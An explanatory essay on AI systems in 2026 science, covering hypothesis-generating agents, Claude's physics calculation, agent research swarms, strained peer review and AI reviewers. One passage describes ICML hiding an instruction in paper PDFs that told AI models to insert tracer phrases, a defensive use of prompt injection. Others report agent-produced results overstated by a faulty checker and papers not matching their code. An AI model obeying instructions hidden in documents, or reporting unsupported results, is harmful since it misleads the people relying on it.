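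Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many published results assumed the Riemann hypothesis and no longer need to. Using the proof's ideas to solve other problems is harder, because someone first has to work out what those ideas are.

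## Laboratory and computational science outside AI

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but testing whether a drug kills cancer cells requires someone to grow the cells, add the drug and measure what happens. In 2026 AI systems proposed biological hypotheses that held up in such tests, but people still did the laboratory work. In theoretical physics, where the work is calculation, a model did nearly all of it.

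### Robin and Co-Scientist

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that generate hypotheses for biologists. The research organization FutureHouse built Robin, and Google built Co-Scientist on its Gemini models. Both use several agents to search the literature and propose ideas, and Robin can also analyze experimental results. The table shows who did each step in one project with each system.

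| Step | Robin, on an eye disease | Co-Scientist, on leukemia |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the disease | People | People |
| Proposing drugs | Robin | Co-Scientist |
| Choosing which drugs to test | Robin | Oncologists, from the system's top 30 |
| Doing the experiments | People | People |
| Analyzing the data | Robin, with people checking | People |
| Deciding on the next experiment | Robin | People |

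Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. It suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina engulf and digest waste. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists two successful drugs, KL001 and ripasudil, which doctors already use for other purposes. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity. Its analysis showed that ABCA1, the gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, was more active, which might explain the effect.

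In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) call this "one continuous workflow", although people had to do each experiment before Robin could continue. The cells tested included some taken directly from human retinal tissue, as Ghareeb (2026) notes in *Robin*. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's conclusions from the same raw data. Their agreement supports the analysis, but it doesn't show that either drug would help a patient.

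The novelty of the idea is also uncertain. FutureHouse's team says in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed this class of drugs for the disease. The team concedes that the discovery is not a "move 37", the famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo. Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia, so a version with current models might do better.

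Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses in a tournament in which agents compare competing ideas. Each idea has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, that rises when it wins. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the system's drug suggestions for acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five drugs from the top 30, and three of the five inhibited leukemia cells. In a second round, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this cancer. Experts selected three, and one, KIRA6, inhibited leukemia cells.

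The researchers emphasize that one type of leukemia cell was 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as a noncancerous type, but the full results are less encouraging. The table gives the concentration at which the drug had half its maximum effect, so a lower number means greater sensitivity.

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (noncancerous) | 180 |
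| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

A useful cancer drug should harm cancer cells at doses that other cells tolerate. KIRA6 clearly did so for only one of the four leukemia types. For the same effect, HL-60 cells would need about five times the concentration that affects the noncancerous cells, and MOLM-13 cells about ten times. The drug may suit a particular form of the disease, as Gottweis and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't look like a general treatment.

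Half of the eight leukemia drugs worked, but this doesn't show how much Co-Scientist contributed, because the oncologists helped choose the drugs and the tests had no comparison group of drugs they had picked without the system. Co-Scientist also recommended three types of drug for liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown models of the human liver.

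Experts ranked the answers that Co-Scientist and three general-purpose models gave to 11 research problems, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The experts rated the novelty of its ideas 3.64 out of 5 and their likely impact 3.09.

A more impressive result concerned how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. A research group had found the mechanism but, as in a shadow evaluation, the answer was not yet public. Co-Scientist was given a little background, and after two days its top-ranked hypothesis was the same mechanism. This shows that the system can come up with a good explanation, but people had already identified a question worth asking and knew it had an answer.

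### Discoveries in existing data

Some biology needs no new experiments until late in a project, because researchers can start with existing data. Kosmos, a system from some of the researchers behind Robin, searches the literature and analyzes a dataset that a scientist supplies. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) write in *Kosmos* that outside scientists judged 79.4% of 102 statements from the system's reports to be accurate.

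Accuracy was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation, which is usually what readers care about most. Even at the overall accuracy rate, a report with ten statements would have a 10% chance of being entirely correct if errors were independent. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the shadow evaluations showed a similar pattern, in which agents ran experiments well but drew poor conclusions from them.

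In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found an unfamiliar group of enzymes while searching the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents analyzed more than 200,000 sequences. The arrangement of the DNA resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave only high-level direction but did all of the laboratory work. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do.

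Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that a biologist in Copenhagen disputed that the discovery was new, saying his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. This doesn't mean that Claude copied the team's work. Even a perfect automated search of published papers would miss what other laboratories have found but not yet published.

### The nine-loop calculation

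In August 2026, Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, challenged AI companies to solve a hard problem from his old field. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), he listed several unsolved calculations of scattering amplitudes, the formulas physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. Physicists make these formulas more accurate by adding corrections called loops, but each extra loop makes the calculation much harder.

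One of the problems was to calculate a six-particle amplitude to nine loops in N=4 super Yang–Mills theory. Physicists can use this simplified theory to develop methods, though it does not describe the real world. Lance Dixon of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory and his colleagues had reached eight loops in 2023. Von Hippel expected the ninth to need more computing power than academics could afford, unless an AI system found a way around the limit.

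Two physicists at Anthropic gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Science, the company's scaffold for scientific work. According to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), they named the amplitude in their prompt, told Claude they were going to bed, and asked for a progress report every four to six hours. Claude produced the answer a few days later.

It used a method that Dixon and his collaborators had developed, known as the bootstrap, which works somewhat like a sudoku:

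1. Write a general formula that includes every term the answer might contain, with an unknown number in front of each term.
2. Use known symmetries and laws of physics to rule out values for those numbers.
3. Continue until only one solution remains.

Claude did this both by solving for the amplitude directly and by solving for a simpler quantity, called a form factor, and converting the result into the amplitude. The form-factor method began with 1.85 million unknowns, too many to fit in the computer's memory. Claude used a known relationship between the two quantities to predict part of the answer, then used symmetry to reduce the problem to 76,000 unknowns. It calculated with whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. Even a restricted part of the final formula has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

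Dixon spent two weeks checking the answer and confirmed that it was correct. His check is good evidence because he had the earlier results and knew how such calculations fail. The two routes also agreed, although the same model carried out both.

Unlike Dixon's check, the evidence that Claude worked almost unaided depends on Anthropic's word, so it is weaker. Anthropic paid von Hippel to write about the result in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026). On his own blog, in *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), he explains that the company could suggest only light edits, and that he has no reason to doubt its account but hasn't seen the model's logs.

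The calculation needed far less computing than von Hippel had expected. The two routes together cost a few thousand dollars, mostly for running Claude. The calculation for the direct route cost about $100, enough to rent 96 processors for a week. Von Hippel concludes that the result shows a lot about what a theoretical physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do. It doesn't show that AI can get around a real shortage of computing power, because Claude had very carefully followed a known method.

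People using less AI help reached nine loops at about the same time. The physicist He Song and two colleagues in China published the core of the result on 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. GPT-6 helped them calculate some of the constraints, but they designed the overall approach themselves.

Finding a calculation that matters can be harder than doing it. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found applications for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that these applications were often correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts steered the work toward questions that mattered in their fields. The newest models score much higher on Terminal-Bench Science, but it doesn't measure the ability to find such questions,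 because people have already chosen the tasks.

### Why experiments are harder to automate

An AI system can rank thousands of drugs quickly, but it can't make cells grow faster. Gottweis and colleagues considered large-scale laboratory testing of Co-Scientist's hypotheses infeasible because of the time and resources required. A 12-month project with nine months of laboratory work would still take nine months if AI did everything else instantly.

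Measurements are also noisy, so a system that proposes many hypotheses will produce many false successes. If 50 of 1,000 proposed drugs really work, a test that detects 80% of the working drugs and wrongly passes 5% of the others would give 40 true successes and about 48 false ones. A second, independent test of the drugs that passed would leave 32 true successes and only two or three false ones, but it would cost more and discard eight working drugs. If both tests used the same contaminated cells, the second might repeat the first's errors. The proof checker Lean, by contrast, has no comparable rate of chance errors.

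Even an accurate laboratory measurement may not show whether a drug will help patients. Binimetinib, one of the successful drugs in the first leukemia test, inhibited some of the cells at only 2 nanomolar. But in an earlier clinical trial, it had shown limited benefit on its own in patients whose leukemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it for newly diagnosed patients instead, and only another trial could show whether that would work.

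Experimenters do not write down everything they know. A technician may recognize unhealthy cells by sight or know that a procedure fails when someone rushes a particular step. Scientists also publish their failures less often than their successes. Co-Scientist has little access to these negative results, and because it relies on open-access papers, it can also miss paywalled studies. It may recommend an experiment that another laboratory has already tried without success.

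### How much AI can do without laboratory hands

One reply is that these limits apply to handling materials, while AI can already do the thinking. Robin's hypotheses and data analysis support this view, as do the research swarms that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran on ordinary coding agents without giving them any scientific ideas. The agents produced theoretical work in five areas, including thermodynamics and catalysis. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months. In a sixth area, the agents could only propose laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet run.

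Better reasoning could also shorten the laboratory work. If an AI system chose drugs so well that researchers needed half as many experiments, the nine months in the laboratory might become four and a half. The leukemia study can't show whether Co-Scientist does this, because the oncologists narrowed its list before testing. Kosmos's weak interpretations are another reason to doubt that AI can take over all of the thinking. The reply is most convincing for literature searches, data analysis and calculations with known methods, and less convincing for choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

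Robots could remove some of the delay. The robot scientist Adam ran its own yeast experiments in the 2000s, but only within a narrow problem that people had set up. Robin and Co-Scientist can consider a much wider range of ideas but need people to test them. Both *Nature* papers list stronger connections to automated laboratories as a priority, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Such a laboratory could run more experiments and repeat them more consistently, within the rules on hazardous materials, but it could also repeat a badly designed experiment thousands of times.

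## Peer review when papers cost little to produce

Laboratory work limits how fast AI systems can produce results in biology. Theory and computer experiments don't require laboratory work, so the slow step there is now checking the results. Journals and conferences leave much of that checking to volunteer reviewers.

### What reviewers check and what they trust

Reviewers mostly judge a paper's argument and take the work behind it on trust. NeurIPS tells them to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Tang and colleagues thought AI-written papers did not deserve this good faith, so they had the FARS reviewers check the artifacts.

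Reviewers miss most mistakes even when they look for them, and training helped little in the trials with planted errors that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a particular error, about the rate in those trials, all three would miss it about a third of the time. A paper with three such errors would still contain at least one after review about 72% of the time.

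Reviewers' verdicts also vary. The average scores from the two NeurIPS committees that disagreed on 23% of papers in 2021 had a correlation of only 0.58, so one committee's scores accounted for about a third of the variation in the other's. The FARS reviewers disagreed to a similar degree. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, 28% received identical ratings and 4% received both a 0 and a 6.

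### More papers than reviewers can read

FARS produced 166 papers in a 17-day run, an average of one every two and a half hours. If a conference gave each paper three reviewers who spent four hours each, a paper would take twelve hours to review. Keeping up with this one system would take about 14 people reviewing eight hours a day, seven days a week. Reviewing all 166 papers would take nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

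The actual FARS review fell short of this standard. In about three weeks, its 55 volunteers gave three reviews to only 47 papers, and 26 papers received none. A conference could save time by rejecting obviously bad papers after a quick look, but if papers are cheap to produce, extra submissions could easily use up the time saved. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an estimate that a machine can produce a conference submission for about two dollars. They also cite a figure of more than 100 million hours for the time reviewers spent on journal papers in 2020, before any of these systems existed.

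Submissions to arXiv are already rising quickly. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double and then only two to double again. Those in September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. Growth has been faster in arXiv's AI category, where monthly submissions rose more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response.

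Most of this growth probably comes from people who use AI to work faster, not from end-to-end systems. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the detection company Pangram scanned all 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and estimated that only 9% were more than half AI-generated. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite early measurements that associate the use of generative AI with 36% to 60% more preprints. That association may exaggerate the effect, because researchers who already write a lot may adopt new tools sooner. Both findings predate the strongest current models.

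### The Purdue swarm experiment

The research swarms that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran at Purdue University, without supplying any scientific ideas, produced more work than the two researchers could check. They released it in September 2026. Their procedure had three steps:

1. *Describe a scope.* The narrowest was a single topic in quantum computing. The widest was a whole field, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which looks for the best solution to problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Some prompts also described a particular researcher's interests.
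2. *Provide resources.* The agents had a collection of papers, which they had usually gathered themselves, along with specialist software and full access to the computer they ran on.
3. *Ask for progress and don't stop.* The prompt asked for substantial, original and correct contributions, and explained that a publishable result was "a milestone, not a stopping point". A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

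The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, mostly on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Thousands of them ran over a few weeks, all on one machine. They were later prompted to write papers and to prove some results in Lean. The two researchers chose which of the agents' suggested topics to write up but didn't correct any of the science.

| Area | Potential papers | Complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
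| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 22 | 14 | 937 |
| Quantum interior-point methods | 15 | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics | 2 | 1 | 59 |
| Catalysis | None; 8 proposed experimental programs | None | 33 |

Most of the 45 potential papers claim small advances of the kind that ordinary journals usually publish. A few claim larger advances, including one that disproves a published conjecture with a Lean proof. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the researchers could read in a week.

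Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that checking all 53 papers and programs would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. They assumed three days for each, which they consider too low if anything. They have not yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts.

One episode shows why a quick read would not be enough. The agents reported certified results for 269 of 289 standard test problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the results survived a recheck, and a new run raised the number to 203. The researchers had not spotted the problem, and they acknowledge that agents found every known error before any person had looked at the work.

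Gusev and Bernal Neira argue from this experience that peer review now fails before a paper reaches a reviewer. Journals assume that the author has already checked the work and that reviewers are giving it a second check. If the author can't check it, the reviewers' check is the first, and they have even less time for each paper than the author did. In their view, recruiting more reviewers or detecting machine-written text won't help, because neither replaces the author's check. They also think that ignoring the output would be a waste, since much of it may be sound.

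### Rules for authors

Research publishers have mostly responded with limits on submissions and penalties for careless authors. arXiv lets authors use AI as a tool but requires them to report significant use and take full responsibility for their papers' contents. It tightened its rules three times in 2026.

On 21 January, arXiv began to require first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Previously, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. In May, 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked an AI model's output. Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include citations of papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new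 papers a month. Boboris calls this limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

ICLR relies more on disclosure. For the 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on how its authors used AI. (LLM stands for large language model.) Authors must disclose whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods, interpreted results or helped with proofs. ICLR recommends disclosure, but does not require it, when AI found the research topic or drafted the text. If a model introduces a substantial falsehood, ICLR treats this as an ethics violation by the authors and may reject the paper without review.

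ICLR's sample disclosure includes the sentence "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work." Gusev and Bernal Neira could not truthfully have signed this for most of their 45 papers. The rule therefore depends on the check that they found they couldn't do, though it at least forces authors who skip the check to either admit that or lie.

At its 2026 conference, NeurIPS restricted AI-written text in position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting experiments. The organizers of the position paper track objected that submitting such text "externalises the cost of verifying that work" and leaves reviewers to do the checking. Journals generally require authors to disclose their use of AI.

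Disclosure rules depend on honesty, and most people may not comply. In an experiment cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, only about a fifth of the participants who wrote with a model mentioned it.

### Rules for reviewers

Many reviewers also use AI. Pangram estimated that 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated, and it found signs of AI use in more than half. ICLR already required reviewers to disclose AI use that year.

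For 2027, ICLR has added a stricter condition. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows reviewers limited use of AI, but anyone who uses it to write or edit a review must also submit an original assessment in their own words, along with their exchanges with the model. If the final review differs substantially from that assessment, ICLR treats this as misrepresentation and can reject every paper the reviewer has submitted. This should discourage reviewers from asking a model for an opinion they haven't formed themselves, since they would have to write most of a review anyway.

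In its *LLM Policy* for 2026, ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, tried to accommodate both authors who didn't want reviewers to give their papers to a model and reviewers who were used to working with one. Some reviewers agreed to use no AI, while others could use it to understand a paper and polish their writing. The organizers assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, reviewers who broke the rule they were assigned could have all their own submissions rejected.

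Rules on whether reviewers may use AI may matter more for trust than for which papers are accepted. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a randomized experiment at a large conference in which papers received nearly the same scores and decisions whether or not their reviewers were allowed to use AI.

### Catching people who break the rules

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML enforced its ban. For each paper, the organizers chose two random phrases from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, hidden from human readers, that told any AI model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF and pasted the model's answer into the review form, the organizers could detect it by looking for the phrases.

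The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, from 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers themselves, and ICML rejected their 497 papers. The rejections also penalized any co-authors.

False accusations were very unlikely. Agarwal and colleagues calculate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the method would wrongly flag even one review across the whole conference, and a person checked every case. But the method could miss many offenders, so the 795 reviews are a minimum. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was public for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer could avoid it by rewriting the model's answer.

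Ordinary text detectors cover more cases because they look for signs of machine writing in any text, but their errors are harder to measure. Pangram labeled nearly all the reviews from ICLR 2022, held before AI writing tools were widely available, as fully human, which suggests a low rate of false alarms. But by Pangram's count, about 60,000 of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were not entirely AI-generated, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them would mean about 600 false accusations.

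Gusev and Bernal Neira cite research showing that AI-text detectors more often wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language, and that rewording a text can keep it from being flagged. For these reasons, ICLR used detectors in 2026 only to select papers and reviews for a person to check. It punished authors or reviewers only if that person found concrete evidence, such as an invented reference or a false claim.

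Invented references are good evidence because anyone can look them up, but they may not stay common for long. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI research tools that retrieve real papers and found that such tools almost never invent a source. But they sometimes cite a real paper for something it doesn't support. An automated database search would confirm that the paper exists, but someone would have to read it to find the mistake.

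arXiv looks for offenders with a detection algorithm and also relies on complaints from readers. Research-integrity experts welcomed its one-year ban but warned that it may be impossible to enforce on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

### Whether better filters would be enough

Imperfect filters can still help, because many bad papers have obvious faults. A program that finds a missing reference or an excessive page count saves a reviewer hours. Penalties can also change what authors do before they submit, since someone who risks a year's ban for one careless paper has a good reason to read it first.

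A limit on submissions can help in the same way. If checking a paper takes three working days, an author can check two papers a month in six days, but ten would take 30, more working days than a month contains. By allowing only two a month, arXiv gives authors a reason to submit their best work and enough time to read it.

But a submission limit doesn't make anyone read the papers, and authors can get around it. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups can take turns. The limit also delays good work. A single submitter would need almost two years to post the 45 Purdue papers, even if all were correct. Avasthi objects that arXiv is letting its volunteer moderators' time determine how much science enters the record, and that even rejected papers count toward the limit.

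No filter of this kind would have caught the mistake in the Purdue agents' test results. The problem was in what the checking program accepted, so the report could have had perfect formatting and real references and still been wrong. A text detector could only have shown that a machine wrote it, which the researchers had openly stated. Someone had to examine the program itself to find the error, and a reviewer who did that would be doing the author's job.

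Gusev and Bernal Neira are right that filters can't replace the author's check, but they go too far in suggesting that filters don't affect it. A simpler option was to stop the agents sooner. Their backlog grew because they kept asking for more results, and an author who submits only what they have read adds no unchecked work to anyone's queue. But some correct and useful results would then stay unpublished, or the agents would never find them.

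## AI systems as peer reviewers

An AI system can review a paper in minutes, often for less than a dollar, so some conferences and journals are testing whether AI could take over part of the reviewing. Experts now often prefer AI systems' criticisms to those of human reviewers. AI reviewers are less reliable at deciding whether a paper is good enough to accept, and they tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

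### How an automated reviewer reaches a verdict

The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, that imitates the process at a conference:

1. The model reads the paper along with the NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers.
2. It scores the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection.
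3. It does this five times, each time without seeing its other reviews.
4. The model then acts as an area chair, reads the five reviews and gives a final verdict.

Yamada and colleagues compared the AI reviewer's verdicts with ICLR's decisions. They tested it separately on papers from 2025, because the model's training data ended before then and it could not have memorized the outcomes. Its balanced accuracy on these papers was 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. A reviewer that rejected everything would match most of a selective conference's decisions, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

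The human figure is also 66% and comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees. But the AI reviewer and the human committees made opposite kinds of mistakes. The table also includes the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Zhang and colleagues tested on 200 ICLR papers.

| Reviewer | Share accepted of papers that the conference accepted | Share accepted of papers that the conference rejected | Balanced accuracy |
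|---|---|---|---|
| A second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer (ICLR 2025) | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer (ICLR 2025) | 76% | 52% | 62% |

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and would normally accept 320. At these rates, The AI Scientist's reviewer would accept about 620, more than half of which the conference would have rejected. A second human committee would accept about 270, 43% of which the conference would have rejected. The AI reviewer would therefore be a poor filter. A higher threshold would make it stricter, but it would also reject more good papers.

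The comparison is limited because, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge, the human and AI figures come from different conferences with different papers. Human decisions are also an unreliable standard, so the AI reviewer may have been right to accept some papers ICLR rejected.

### Criticisms that experts prefer

King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest claim for AI reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. (This is Gary King of Harvard, not the King who led the robot scientist project.) They used 124 papers that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their review as high or very high quality.

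Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. The first time, it had only the manuscript and the instructions given to human reviewers. The second time, it had a prompt designed for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per paper. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared pairs of AI and human reviews, overall and on the topics relevant to each paper. Former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews came from AI, judged a sample of the pairs.

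The AI reviews scored better than the human reviews on every measure. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to check whether the AI judge just preferred AI prose. This was sensible because when *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 automated measures of review quality on reworded human reviews, 23 gave significantly different scores although the content was the same.

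The result is about the quality of advice. rapidPeer asks reviewers to help the author improve the draft and tells them not to focus on whether it meets a journal's standard. King and Worthington didn't test whether the AI could pick out the papers worth publishing or whether its advice led to better revisions.

The largest trial of AI reviewing was at AAAI's 2026 conference, where each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then criticized and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.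 The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. However, respondents thought the AI reviews put too much emphasis on minor issues and contained more technical errors than the human reviews. Of the committee members who responded, 49% said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 47% said it had raised a concern that a human would have had difficulty finding.

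People chose whether to answer the survey, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. They may have been harsher on the human reviewers, whose scores could get their papers rejected. Committee members' preference for the AI reviews was weaker. Only 14% of respondents on the committee said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

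In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 review comments on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists, who worked in the same subfields as the papers, judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
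|---|---|---|
| Each paper's top-rated human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| Each paper's lowest-rated human reviewer | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, but more of their correct criticisms were important. Each AI review was limited to five criticisms, which may have helped by encouraging the AI reviewers to leave out trivial ones. The human reviewers had no limit and made about nine each.

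The AI reviewers were particularly useful for tedious checks. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the researchers had used. The scientist rating the review was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

### Weaker judgments about whole papers

Spotting a problem in a paper is easier than judging how much it matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the Stanford AI reviewer gave accepted ICLR papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a difference of 0.25 points. Human reviewers gave the same papers averages of 6.54 and 5.02, a difference of 1.52.

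This comparison is unfair to the AI reviewer, because ICLR used those human scores to decide which papers to accept. A fairer comparison would be with a second group of human reviewers. If their scores correlated at 0.58 with the first group's, as in the NeurIPS experiment, we would expect their scores for accepted and rejected papers to differ by about 0.9 points. That is still more than three times the Stanford reviewer's difference.

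The Stanford reviewer also rates AI-written papers much more favorably than people do. It gave 102 of the FARS papers an average of 5.06, while the human volunteers' average rating was 3.17 on a similar scale. The Stanford reviewer had only the manuscripts, while the volunteers also had access to the code and logs, which may explain part of the difference. It gave the ResearchArena papers from Claude Code an average of 5.45, about the same as for human submissions to ICLR, although nearly a third of the Claude Code papers didn't match their code and results.

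Tests at medical journals have had mixed results. King and Worthington report that Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that the humans made more detailed and varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks critical judgment. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and Gemini on 300 ophthalmology manuscripts. The models were indecisive about which papers to accept, and the researchers advised against using them.

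AI reviewers did better at a cardiology journal. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that AI recommendations matched the journal's decisions on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The human reviewers' majority view matched on 23 of the 32 manuscripts that had one (72%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI reviewers weren't noticeably more lenient, backing eight of the 20 rejected papers, while the human majority backed seven of 16. Two editors who didn't know who had written each review rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven aspects of quality.

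Some of the disagreement probably comes from the age of the models. ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini are much weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody seems to have repeated the ICLR tests with the newest models. But a newer model isn't always a better reviewer. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their study, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the valuable points that human reviewers had made, compared with 38% for the older Opus 4.5.

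The studies also test different tasks, and AI reviewers do best when judges rate their comments and worse when they have to sort good papers from bad. The most common weakness that Kim and colleagues recorded, ignorance of a field's norms, may help explain why. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. This was true, but the physicists at CERN normally keep that material within their collaboration, and the scientist rating the review called the comment irrelevant. An AI reviewer that can't tell a serious fault from normal practice may write many accurate comments and still reach the wrong verdict.

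AI reviewers also sometimes miss information that is in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias in its data, although the paper described the correction in detail. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) reports a similar division of strengths. James Zou, who helped run an experiment that gave human reviewers AI assistance on about 20,000 reviews, found that AI is very good at spotting gaps but that people still need to make the judgment calls.

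### Bias and manipulation

AI reviewers often judge the same science differently when it is worded differently. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote papers without changing their scientific content. Changing how confident the writing sounded had a strong and consistent effect on AI reviewers' evaluations, while changing how much it sounded like a native English speaker's had much less effect. Human reviewers may share this bias, but each affects only a few papers, whereas one model could apply the same bias to every submission at a conference.

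AI-assisted reviews have already affected which papers are accepted. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) examined reviews from ICLR 2024. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. For a borderline paper, getting an AI-assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by about 4.9 percentage points. Reviewers were using older models, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

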